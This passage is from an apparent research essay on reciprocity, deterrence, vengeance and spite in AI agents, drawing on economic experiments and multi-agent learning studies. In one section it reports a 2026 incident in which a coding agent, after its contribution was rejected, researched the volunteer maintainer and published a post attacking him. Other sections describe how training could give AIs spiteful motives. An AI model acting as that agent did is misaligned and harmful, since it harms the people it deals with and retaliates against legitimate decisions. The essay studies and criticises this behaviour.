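1. It estimates how much more the partner will gain from the move it made than from the cooperative move.
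2. It adds this amount to the partner's debt.
3. If the debt passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for long enough to cost the partner more than the debt, and then returns to cooperation.

They tested this in a game called Coins. Picking up any coin earns a player 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes the other player lose 2 points. The table shows average scores.

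| Strategy | Score against itself | Loss from facing a defector, compared with defecting too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Always play selfishly | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Keep an account | 63 | 16 | +33 |
| Never forgive a deviation | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only the strategy that kept an account made cooperation the better choice for its partner. Selfish learners paired with it learned to cooperate, and both players did better. The unforgiving strategy failed because it treated any move it would not have made itself as a betrayal, even a harmless one. Measuring what a move is worth to the partner avoids most of these false alarms.

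The designer still has to define cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich defined it as maximizing combined reward, but noted that people also care about how the reward is divided and that a designer could use the Fehr–Schmidt function instead.

The account requires the agent to see its partner's moves and estimate their consequences. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, tried a rule that needs neither. The agent cooperates while its own total reward is above a threshold, which is set between the reward it would expect with a cooperating partner and the reward it would expect with a defecting one. In one of their games, two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. An agent that catches few mature fish can infer that the other has been taking the young ones.

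Judging a partner by results fails when harm is rare and random. In a version of the video game Pong, scoring gave a player 1 point and took 2 from the other. Agents that judged by results did about as well there as agents that judged moves. The researchers then changed the loss to 20 points with a probability of one in ten, which kept the average loss at 2. In games of 1,000 steps, a partner gained 5.7 points by defecting against the agent that judged by results, but still lost 2.5 by defecting against the one that judged moves.

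An agent that judges others only by results can also punish someone who acted fairly. Suppose someone divides money by rolling one of two dice, one that usually gives an equal split and one that usually gives an unequal split. If he picks the fairer die but it gives an unequal split, an agent that looks only at its reward will count him as a defector. People make this mistake too. Peysakhovich and Lerer cite an experiment by Fiery Cushman and colleagues in which participants' responses depended heavily on how the die landed. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that good agents will need information about both the choice and its result.

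Despite its name, the "intention-based" strategy judges a move by its expected consequences, not by why someone chose it. It captures part of what Falk and colleagues found in the mini-ultimatum games. If cooperation means offering the most equal split available, a proposer who keeps 8 out of 10 owes 3 when he could have offered 5/5, and nothing when his only alternative was to keep everything.

The debt doesn't capture other aspects of intention. It equals the partner's gain, so a partner who gives up 5 points to make the agent lose 20 reduces his debt. People would probably consider this much worse than ordinary greed. A partner who takes the wrong coin because he can't tell the colours apart owes as much as one who takes it deliberately. To correct either problem, the agent would have to infer what its partner wanted and believed, and behaviour alone may not reveal this.

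In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) wanted agents to match degrees of cooperation instead of switching between two extremes. They penalized some agents, called imitators, by the squared difference between their own "niceness" and a selfish learner's. In one version, they defined niceness by hand, for example as the amount of waste an agent had recently cleaned. In the other, the imitator learned to estimate how much each of the selfish learner's actions raised or lowered the imitator's own future reward.

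Both versions got the selfish agent to cooperate, because the group soon copied anything harmful it did. In Cleanup, it periodically went to the river, and the four imitators followed. In a group made up only of copies of the selfish agent, cleaning quickly declined. But in Coins, neither version achieved the near-perfect cooperation of Lerer and Peysakhovich's strategy, perhaps because gradual responses are harder for a partner to notice.

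The learned measure compares each action with what the partner would do on average in that situation. If the estimates are accurate, a partner's usual behaviour therefore scores zero, or neutral, even if the partner habitually cheats. The imitator also uses the same estimates to judge its own actions, which works only if both players have the same abilities and payoffs, so Eccles and colleagues say that the method doesn't apply to asymmetric games. Squaring the difference also penalises an imitator for being nicer than its partner as much as for being less nice.

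*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that changes its objective depending on the gap between the two players' payoffs. When the gap is small, the agent mostly looks for strategies that raise the total payoff, and when it is large, the agent mostly tries to close it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where cooperation gave the other player twice what the cooperator gave up, two selfish learners ended up cooperating in only about 6% of simulations. When one of the two used this rule instead, most pairs ended up cooperating. Payoffs are equal under mutual defection, so the agent tries some cooperation to raise the total. If it falls behind, it makes further cooperation conditional, until the selfish partner also does better by cooperating. The agent can get stuck when payoffs are equal but low and neither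 player can raise the total alone, as happens in some games that require coordination.

### Letting data set the weights

A designer can also combine specification and inference by taking the form of the preferences from a theory and the numbers from people's choices. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, did this to predict human choices with GPT-4o, a language model that newer ones have since replaced. Following Charness and Rabin, they wrote instructions describing an imaginary person with ratings from 1 to 10 for self-interest, concern for efficiency and dislike of inequality. They then searched for three sets of ratings for which the model's combined answers best matched human choices in six of Charness and Rabin's dictator games.

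The error is the average difference between the predicted and actual shares of people choosing an option, so 0.10 means 10 percentage points.

| Test | No added instructions | Fitted instructions based on theory |
|---|---|---|
| Six games used for fitting | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Twenty two-stage games, first mover | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Twenty two-stage games, second mover | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Eight new three-player games | 0.259 | 0.206 |

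For comparison, they fitted instructions about the person's love of the television series *New Girl*, passion for taxidermy and ability to swim. No combination of these ratings improved on the plain model, even in the six games used for fitting. In the new three-player games, which 494 people played, these instructions had an error of 0.264, and the error of the theory-based instructions was about 22% lower.

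That last test is the most informative, because the model's training data may well have included Charness and Rabin's published results, but not the new games. It also produced the smallest improvement. The comparison with taxidermy is also weak. It shows that fitting arbitrary instructions isn't enough, but comparing against a rival theory of social preferences would have been a harder test.

The fitted numbers aren't utility weights either. One of the three imaginary people scored 7 for efficiency and 10 for both self-interest and dislike of inequality, and the language model determined what such a person would do when these conflicted. Another scored 10 for self-interest and at most 2 for the other two. A forecast should include that person because some people are selfish, but that doesn't mean an AI should sometimes act selfishly. To use this method for an AI's own values, a designer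 would have to decide which of the fitted motives to keep.

### Principles in words

AI developers also specify values in ordinary language. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models lists fairness, justice and equality among many values to weigh, in no particular order. Under the constitution, Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm would be and whether those affected consented to it. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. It should be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, and may treat agents that show ill intent with suspicion. This is a mild form of intention-based reciprocity, because the response to ill will is caution.

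The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec treat fairness largely as consistency, meaning that the assistant judges similar cases by similar standards. Consistency differs from inequity aversion because an assistant could apply the same standard to everyone and still approve of very unequal payoffs.

Neither document gives a formula for how much one person should give up for another, so two people could agree with every sentence in both and still expect the model to divide 10 dollars differently. Leaving out a formula avoids committing the model to a bad one and lets it consider effort, need or consent, which the economists' functions mostly omit. But it also leaves training to set the trade-off, and nobody can read the result directly.

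A model may also learn to apply such principles only in familiar settings. To test this for fairness, researchers could train a model on written principles and then present the same division of money as a gift, a wage negotiation and a currency trade. Cook and colleagues' models became less generous when a dictator game looked like a trade, and a principle applied only when a question is recognisably about fairness would fail in the same way.

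## Punishing to deter and wanting others to suffer

The envious agents in Harvest fined others because their objective rewarded them for closing the gap with richer agents. An agent with no interest in anyone's losses might impose the same fines because fining keeps the apples growing.

An agent that punishes to deter harms a wrongdoer only to improve future behaviour, while a vengeful agent values harm to a perceived wrongdoer for its own sake. Vengefulness is one form of spite, which *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. Other forms include a general wish to harm others and a wish to harm members of a particular group.

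The economists' models of negative reciprocity describe vengefulness. In Rabin's model, a player gains utility from hurting someone who has been unkind, even if the game ends there and nobody learns from the punishment.

### Telling the motives apart

Deterrence and vengefulness often lead to the same behaviour, so telling them apart requires situations in which punishment can't do any good, or does no more good than a milder response.

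| Situation | Deterrent punisher | Vengeful agent | Agent spiteful towards everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will know about the punishment | holds back | punishes | does harm |
| The two will never deal with each other again | holds back, unless others would benefit | punishes | does harm |
| A milder penalty would work as well | chooses the milder one | may choose the harsher one | may choose the harsher one |
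| The other party has done nothing wrong | holds back | holds back | does harm |

These tests can mislead. A vengeful agent may hold back because it would lose too much by punishing, so a tester should keep that loss small. An agent that isn't vengeful may still punish in secret. It may have committed itself in advance to punishing every offence, because a reputation for never making exceptions deters people better than case-by-case judgement, and so carry out some punishments that do no good in themselves. A person may do the same out of habit.

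### How selfish players can keep each other honest

Punishment can sustain cooperation even if nobody wants others to suffer. Suppose two selfish players meet repeatedly, and in each round each can give up $1 so that the other receives $3. The table shows what the first player earns per round.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | $2 | −$1 |
| Player defects | $3 | $0 |

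In a single round, defecting always earns $1 more. If there is a 90% chance of another round after each one, the game lasts ten rounds on average. If both players also follow a rule of permanent retaliation, they cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating can then expect 10 × $2 = $20, while one who defects gets $3 at once and nothing afterwards. More generally, if δ is the chance of another round, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/3.

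Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, also deters defection. A player who defects against it saves $1 now but loses $3 if there is a next round, an expected loss of $2.70.

The two rules differ greatly when players make mistakes. If each player accidentally does the opposite of what he intends 5% of the time, the chance that neither has slipped after ten rounds is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Under permanent retaliation, the first slip ends cooperation for good. Under tit-for-tat, after a single slip the players take turns retaliating until another slip interrupts the pattern. The next table gives average earnings if such a game went on indefinitely and both players used the same rule.

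| Rule | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | $0.10 |
| Tit-for-tat | $1.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, but forgiving a third of defections | $1.75 |
| Always cooperate | $1.90 |

Two players earn the most together if they always cooperate, but either could earn more by defecting. The forgiving version of tit-for-tat still deters defection. With a 90% chance of another round, defecting saves a player $1 but costs them an expected $1.62 in the next round. A player who punishes only to deter would therefore choose the forgiving rule over the strict one, while a vengeful player might not.

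Vengefulness would fix a weakness in tit-for-tat. If both players use tit-for-tat and one defects, the other can save $1 by retaliating, but this provokes a further retaliation with an expected cost of $2.70. A purely selfish player would let the defection pass, and a partner who foresaw this could defect freely. A vengeful player would retaliate anyway, which makes the threat believable. The threat of permanent retaliation is believable even from selfish players, because once each expects the other to defect whatever happens, cooperating only loses them $1.

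### Why people punish

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players in public-goods games pay to reduce each other's earnings after seeing what each player contributed. In some of their experiments, players knew they would not meet the same people again, so a selfish player would never have paid. Many players paid anyway, mostly to punish those who contributed little. The threat of punishment alone raised contributions immediately.

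This doesn't show that they were vengeful. Someone who loses money for free-riding may contribute more to his next group, so punishing him could be a costly favour to strangers. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) removed this possibility in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* by letting people impose punishments that the offender would never learn about. Victims and uninvolved observers both used hidden punishment frequently, which a wish to deter the offender can't explain.

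Deterrence still seems to matter to people. *Does suffering suffice?* points out that people punished significantly more when the punishment wasn't hidden. It also suggests that people who punish in secret may be following a habit they developed to protect their reputation. If so, hidden punishment doesn't prove that anyone values suffering for its own sake, although the habit would still lead people to cause suffering that does no good.

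People's judgements about crime also fit deterrence poorly. Deterring an offence that usually goes undetected takes a heavier penalty, because potential offenders will discount a penalty they expect to escape. In *Why do we punish?* (2002), 336 people responded strongly to how serious an offence was but not to how likely it was to be detected or how common it was. In a further study of 351 people, participants said they strongly favoured deterrence, but the sentences they gave seemed to depend only on what the offender deserved.

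Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019), in *Revenge*, review research of this kind and conclude that deterrence may be among the least influential motives for revenge. People mention deterrence when asked to justify their revenge, and report feeling better about it if the offender has changed. But when they decide how severe a punishment should be, they try to match the offence more than to prevent another. Vengeful people also tend to feel less safe from future harm than others do, though this is weaker evidence, since living among dangerous people could make someone both vengeful and afraid.

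Deterrence may still be the reason humans evolved to take revenge. Anger may have protected people's ancestors from exploitation even if they were thinking only about getting even. But people can still act on a motive where it no longer serves the purpose it evolved for. Revenge may not even deter wrongdoing well in ordinary life, as Elshout, Nelissen and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Real-life revenge may not effectively deter norm violations*.

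### Punishing the generous

People also punish those who contribute as much as they do, or more. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same public-goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens, and each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member. Players earned 32 tokens each if all four contributed everything, and 20 if nobody contributed. In one condition, players could then anonymously spend a token to deduct three from another member.

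Punishment of free-riders was fairly similar across the cities, but what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, the punishment of people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, varied widely. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some other cities players punished generous members as harshly as free-riders. The option to punish therefore affected average contributions very differently from city to city.

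| City | Contribution without punishment, out of 20 | Contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Across the 16 cities, contributions tended to be lower where there was more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five. Earlier experiments in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law and in those where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging.

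Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment. Across the sample, players who had lost tokens to punishment in one round punished generous members more in the next. They couldn't see who had punished them, but generous members were the most likely suspects. Herrmann and colleagues mention other possible motives, including a desire for dominance and resentment of people who make others look bad. Some players may even have been trying to increase cooperation. A player who gave 8 tokens and punished someone who gave 10 might have wanted both to give 20, but the punishment would still be labeled "antisocial" because the label depends only on whom people punished.

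An AI that learned from such a group to punish whoever had probably punished it would copy a motive that destroys cooperation. An AI that learned from players in Boston might look much better, although both groups could include people who enjoy revenge.

How often people punish like this outside the laboratory is uncertain. In 2012, the philosopher Francesco Guala accepted that people in the experiments are willing to pay to punish, but doubted that such punishment explains cooperation in everyday life. He argued that field studies of small societies give little evidence that individuals punish free-riders on their own at a loss to themselves. People gossip about, ridicule and avoid offenders, which takes little sacrifice from each of them, or act together through institutions. Laboratory players usually can't do any of this, because the only response the experimenter allows is paying to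 take money from someone. Guala's objection doesn't undermine the evidence of a vengeful motive, since people did pay for punishments that served no purpose. But it is a good reason not to infer from these games how often people act on that motive.

### How training could produce spite

Macé and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict involving advanced AI, describe four ways an AI might come to value harm to others. All four are predictions about training.

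Spite can be useful as a commitment. In the ultimatum game, a responder with a weight of −0.5 on the other's payoff refuses any offer below 2.50 out of 10. A selfish proposer who knows this offers 2.50, but would offer a selfish responder almost nothing. If training favours agents that earn more, it could favour the spiteful one, even though the reward doesn't include harming anyone. This works only if other agents can detect the spite. Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work in which evolution doesn't select for preferences about others' payoffs when nobody can observe those preferences.

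Training may also directly favor harming others. Suppose an agent can either gain 2 points or make its rival lose 5. Gaining 2 points is better if developers select agents by their own scores, but making the rival lose 5 is better if they keep whichever agent finishes ahead. An agent trained in many contests of the second kind may come to value its rivals' losses for their own sake.

An AI may also acquire spite from people. If it learns by imitating someone who often retaliates without benefiting, a spiteful objective may reproduce that person's behaviour well. A system that infers preferences from choices could also infer spite, whether or not the person is spiteful. For example, it might see a shopkeeper refuse to serve a customer who once cheated her. She may want to discourage other cheats, but if the system concludes that she refused because she wants him to suffer, it may look for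 more ways to hurt him.

Finally, a tendency that was useful in training may generalise badly. Human vengeance may be an example, because it sometimes goes far beyond what deterrence requires. Macé and colleagues mention religious doctrines that condemn sinners to eternal torment. They also consider agents that learn to cooperate because each threatens never to forgive a defection. No one defects during training, so no one has to carry out the threat. In the repeated game above, two such players who make no mistakes expect $20 each however terrible the threatened punishment is, so training does not favour a milder one. The harshness appears only later, when a player makes a mistake. A simple wish to hurt defectors may also be easier to learn than how to work out which punishments do any good.

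The imitation route has the best support from human evidence, since people punish even when it serves no further purpose. It is much less clear whether a trained system would then value the harm or only reproduce the behaviour in familiar situations.

### Why spite makes fights more attractive

Two agents dispute 100 units of a resource. The first can offer an equal split, which the second would accept, or demand 70. If the second gives in to the demand, it keeps 30. If it resists, the fight destroys 60 units and leaves each agent with 20.

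A selfish agent gains 20 if its demand succeeds and loses 30 if the other resists, so the demand is worth making only if the chance of a fight is below 40%. If the agent instead puts a weight of w = −0.5 on the other's payoff, its utility is 1.5 × own payoff − 0.5 × other's payoff. An equal split is then worth 75 − 25 = 50, a successful demand 105 − 15 = 90, and a fight 30 − 10 = 20. The agent now gains 40 if the demand succeeds and still loses only 30 if it fails, so it will accept up to a 57% chance of a fight.

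Spite also changes how an agent responds to such a demand. Giving in leaves the agent with 30 and its rival with 70. If the agent has w = −0.5, that outcome is worth 1.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 70 = 10 to it. Fighting is worth 20 to it, so it fights.

| Weight on the other's payoff | Highest risk of a fight worth taking | Response to a demand for 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 29% | gives in |
| 0 | 40% | gives in |
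| −0.5 | 57% | fights |
| −1 | 67% | fights |

The calculation combines two effects that Macé and colleagues describe. The agent finds winning more rewarding because the rival ends up with less, and it minds destruction less because the rival suffers too. At w = −0.5, each unit the rival loses makes up for a third of a unit of the agent's own loss. An agent that is vengeful but not generally spiteful might have a negative weight only after an unfair demand, so it would fight in response to one but wouldn't start the dispute.

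Even with w = −1, both agents would prefer an equal split to a fight. They fight because the agent making the demand doesn't know how the other will respond. Spite makes the first agent willing to accept worse odds and the second more likely to resist. Macé and colleagues also worry that spite could stop AIs with good goals from forming alliances against dangerous ones, and that a spiteful AI might create suffering because it values suffering.

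### Removing spite without inviting exploitation

Macé and colleagues propose several changes to training. Developers could give agents some reward for benefiting others, or select them by their own scores instead of by who wins. They could search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful responses. They could replace zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, with tasks that teach the same skills. They could also remove games like chicken, where an agent does well by convincing its rival that it won't back down. When a system learns from people, developers could filter out vengeful examples or tell the people giving demonstrations how to behave in disputes.

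A filter that removed every punishment would also remove the examples of sensible deterrence, which Macé and colleagues want to keep. Developers therefore need a way to distinguish punishing to deter from wanting others to suffer. The tests above could help, as could methods for examining the reasoning behind a punishment.

They also worry that an AI known to be less spiteful will receive worse offers. In the dispute over 100 units, an agent that could see its rival's preferences would offer 50 to a spiteful rival but demand 70 from a selfish one, so the rival would get 20 fewer units without its spite. If the agent can't see those preferences, it will behave the same way in either case. Removing the rival's spite then makes it better off, because it ends up with 30 units by giving in instead of 20 by fighting.

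Macé and colleagues expect other agents to react little to such changes, because those agents may not know an AI's preferences or may have already committed themselves. They consider reducing spite "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative". This is plausible, but it is in tension with their suggestion that spite could arise as a commitment, which requires other agents to detect it. Both could be true if agents know each other well during training but poorly afterwards. If AIs later become able to inspect each other, exploitation will be a more serious concern.

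Macé and colleagues argue for concentrating on spite because developers might be able to prevent it even if they fail to give an AI the goals they intended. Agents tend to protect their preferences, so a less spiteful disposition could last. But whether this works depends on how training forms goals. If an AI's early tendencies shape its final goals, developers would have to predict both which tendencies will form and how they will combine. Otherwise, developers would have to rely on the final goals matching the training reward in new situations. Macé and colleagues are not confident that either will work, but they consider the research worthwhile, partly because some of the measures may require few resources.

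### A coding agent's attack on a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, after he rejected its work. He describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets language models act on a computer with little supervision. It had submitted a change that made some matplotlib code faster. Shambaugh closed the submission because the project required a human who understood each change and had reserved this task for human contributors.

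The agent searched his past contributions and published a post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. It then replied to the closed submission with a link to the post (Willison, 2026). In its log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), it listed this under "Counterattack" and recorded the lesson "Fight back — Don't accept discrimination quietly".

A human may have been behind the attack. The agent's operator, who came forward anonymously, denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. His evidence includes activity records showing that the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work. The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It contained no instruction to harm anyone,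 but it included instructions not to "stand down" when the agent was right and to push back against intimidation.

If the agent acted alone, the tests give mixed results. The attack was public and the agent made sure Shambaugh saw it, so we don't know what it would have done in secret. It also planned to keep contributing to open-source projects and to monitor whether he responds or "doubles down", so it expected further dealings. Both facts fit an attempt to change his behaviour. Shambaugh saw the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

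The agent's choice of penalty fits deterrence less well. An appeal to matplotlib's other maintainers appears in the log only as something to consider later if the "gatekeeping" continued. An agent trying to get its code accepted with the least harm to others would have started with that appeal. The agent also described the post as a permanent public record. A penalty that stays in place whatever the target does gives him little reason to relent, although it might deter other maintainers. The post was still online after the agent apologised.

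This doesn't establish that the agent valued harm to Shambaugh. It may have overlooked the milder option, or imitated the many angry posts like this online while playing the combative character its file described. General spite seems unlikely, since Shambaugh found no other attacks by the agent. Researchers could test this better by running the same models with the same file and rejecting their code again, but telling some of them that the maintainer was leaving the project and would never see what they wrote. They would first have to find out which model wrote the post, because the operator had switched between models from several companies.

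## Whether an AI should retaliate as people do

MJ Rathbun's resolution to fight back would be easy to understand in a person. If developers want AI systems to have human values, and getting even is one of them, perhaps the agent turned out as it should. The reasoning goes like this:

1. An aligned AI should have human values.
2. People value returning harm for harm.
3. Therefore an aligned AI should value returning harm for harm.

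One argument for making an AI retaliate as people do is that it should copy human values. Another is that people will take advantage of an AI that never retaliates, at the expense of whoever relies on it. This second argument applies even if the AI isn't meant to copy human values.

### Having human values and serving them

Some people value returning harm for harm in some situations. People pay for punishments that the offender will never learn about, but the average Zurich student would still have paid to help someone who had just treated him badly. People also retaliate less than they say they will. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a chatbot or with each other. Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the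 time.

People may also act on a motive without approving of it, as when someone takes revenge but wishes he were a calmer person. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, distinguish the preferences people have from those they would have if they were fully informed and reasoned well. Nobody knows how vengeful people would still be under those conditions.

The claim that an aligned AI should have human values is ambiguous, because an AI can serve a value without sharing it. An assistant can find a fan good seats at a football match without supporting either team. Similarly, an assistant that shares its user's negative reciprocity has its own motive to retaliate when somebody insults it, while one that only serves the user has no reason to do anything unless the insult also affects the user.

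That leaves a weaker claim, that an AI should help people retaliate when they want to.

### Leaving some preferences out

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1977 that moral calculations should ignore preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Suppose three neighbours resent a fourth, and each has a utility of 1.5 × own payoff − 0.5 × the fourth neighbour's payoff. The fourth cares only about his own payoff. An AI that maximised the sum of the four utilities would give his payoff a weight of 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so it would spend up to $3.33 of the other neighbours' money to burn $10 of his.

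Harsanyi left out the resentment because, in his view, utilitarian ethics rests on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of malice. The neighbours' other preferences still count. In 1986 the political theorist Robert Goodin called this sort of filtering "laundering" preferences. He pointed out that people do some of it themselves when they keep quiet in public debate about preferences they would be embarrassed to defend.

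An AI can filter out malicious preferences only if it can tell which motives are behind them. Envy and justified anger can lead to the same refusal, so a system that filtered out malice could easily filter out legitimate complaints too.

Dale and Saad consider whether the origin of a value could also be a reason to leave it out. They borrow an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learn that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a reason to hold it. An evolutionary debunking argument compares natural selection to the pill, because selection favoured whatever helped people's ancestors reproduce, whether or not it matched any moral truth.

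Dale and Saad cite a 2017 paper by Isaac Wiegman that tries to debunk retributive values. The paper argues that if anger at wrongdoers protected people's ancestors from exploitation, it would have done so even if no wrongdoer ever deserved to suffer, so the feeling that they deserve it is poor evidence that they do.

But the same debunking argument also fits gratitude, fairness and love of one's children. Dale and Saad worry that an AI trained to accept some debunking arguments would also discard warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family. Gratitude differs from retribution, however, because returning a favour benefits somebody, so there is a reason to do it even if the feeling behind it is discredited. Harming a wrongdoer without deterring anyone benefits nobody, unless it matters in itself that he gets what he deserves, and the only support for that claim is the intuition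 in question.

Dale and Saad describe debunking arguments as extremely controversial and don't rely on their being sound. They recommend that a running AI err towards changing its values too little in response to such arguments, because wrongly accepting one could make even a safe AI dangerous, whereas wrongly ignoring one leaves it no more dangerous than before. This advice applies to an AI revising the values it already has, not to whether developers should give it retributive values.

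### Desert, and who does the filtering

A defender of retribution can reply that wrongdoers sometimes deserve to suffer. Many philosophers and most legal systems give desert some role in punishment, and on that view an AI that ignored desert would miss something morally important.

But deserved punishment differs from revenge. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in 1981 that retribution is for a wrong and has a limit, whereas revenge may be for a mere slight and need not have one. Retribution also needs no personal tie between punisher and victim. Economists' utility functions for reciprocity describe something closer to revenge. If a player puts a fixed negative weight on an offender's payoff, the player gains from every further dollar the offender loses. People's actual punishments are somewhat closer to retribution, since people try to match the penalty to the offence. An AI that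 acted on desert would have to establish what the offender did and meant, decide what penalty was proportionate and have the authority to impose it. Most societies don't leave this to the injured party. Desert is therefore a better argument for an AI that helps a court than for one that retaliates.

Another reply is that anyone who filters human values imposes their own. A developer who removes vengefulness from an assistant does make a moral choice for millions of users, but leaving it in is also a choice, made for the people those users will retaliate against. Dale and Saad suggest that it may be fine to align a personal assistant with its user's preferences if it can significantly affect only that user. Retaliation doesn't meet this condition because it always affects someone else.

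Dale and Saad propose giving power to a "parliament" of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only if most or all members agreed. This would reduce how much depends on any one person's values. Members who care about consequences and those who care about what people deserve might agree on a proportionate penalty that also worked as a deterrent, but they would not agree on one that only satisfied the victim. Dale and Saad admit that the method loses its appeal where doing nothing is itself dangerous, as in highway driving.

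### The argument from exploitation

In the trust game that Karpus and colleagues used in 2021, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. The second could then choose 70 points each, or 100 for himself and nothing for the first. Among American participants, 75% chose the equal outcome when a human had trusted them, but only 34% did when an AI had.

A first player who shows trust might only be hoping for 70 points, so Karpus and colleagues designed another game in which the partner took a risk with nothing to gain. In that game, 43% of participants returned the kindness when their partner was a human and 22% when it was an AI. Those who exploited the AI also felt less guilty than those who exploited a human. Participants don't seem to have been trying to outscore the AI. In a different game, where defecting would have put them ahead of their partner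 but left them with fewer points, they cooperated about as often with AIs (80%) as with humans (86%).

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with the earlier American data.

| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
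| Trust, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

The gap in the trust game was significantly smaller among Japanese participants than among Americans, and the Japanese gap could be due to chance. Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. Exploiting machines therefore isn't a fixed feature of human nature, and designers can't assume that people will do it at the same rate everywhere.

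Other experiments disagree about when people exploit artificial partners. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) found no difference in how participants treated human and artificial partners in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, although Karpus and colleagues had found a difference. In repeated games, their participants cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans and were more likely to defect while expecting cooperation. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) labelled bots as humans for some participants and as AIs for others. Under both labels, participants cooperated while expecting cooperation in nearly half of their choices, slightly more often when the label was "AI". They relatively rarely defected against a partner they expected to cooperate.

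Exploiting a machine matters most if somebody loses by it. In most of the 2021 games nobody obviously lost, and taking points from a program that can't use them may be sensible. But when Karpus and colleagues told some participants that the AI was earning money for an institution, they still exploited it in the trust game. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues' participants exploited the agent even when it was playing for another person. An assistant that always gives way would probably cost its user money, at least in some countries.

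None of this shows that a machine needs to retaliate. Karpus and colleagues warn that advertising AI as unconditionally benevolent could invite exploitation, but their AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role, so they didn't test a machine that always cooperates. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) did, in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*. They had 1,152 people exchange messages and then play prisoner's dilemmas with humans or with agents built on language models. People cooperated significantly less with agents that always cooperated than with other humans, and less still with selfish agents. They cooperated about as much with "fair" agents as with humans, though these agents balanced their own interest against the common interest and sometimes broke their promises.

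That supports the claim that unconditional kindness works badly. But participants met a new partner in every round, so the fair agents couldn't retaliate against anyone who had cheated them. Their success may not have come from breaking promises either. Cooperation was highest when agents broke a few promises, but that result combines three kinds of agent that also differed in what they said. The fair agents reached more agreements than the others, and people who played with them expected more cooperation from other participants.

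Anwar and Georgalos's chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.2, did retaliate. Its play resembled tit-for-tat, but it punished for longer than people did. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so games averaged five rounds. Against a partner that starts by cooperating and then copies the player's last move, a player can expect 150 points from always cooperating (5 × 30) and 105 from always defecting (37 + 4 × 17). Yet participants who couldn't talk to the chatbot cooperated in only 49% of rounds. One conversation before each game raised this to 84%. With conversation before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the chatbot than with another person, though this gap faded in later games.

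Retaliation made cooperation profitable in this experiment, but it wasn't enough by itself to persuade people to cooperate. We can't tell how much it contributed, because every version of the chatbot retaliated against defections. The experiment also didn't include pairs of humans who couldn't talk, so 49% cooperation may not be low by human standards.

### Refusing, leaving and reporting

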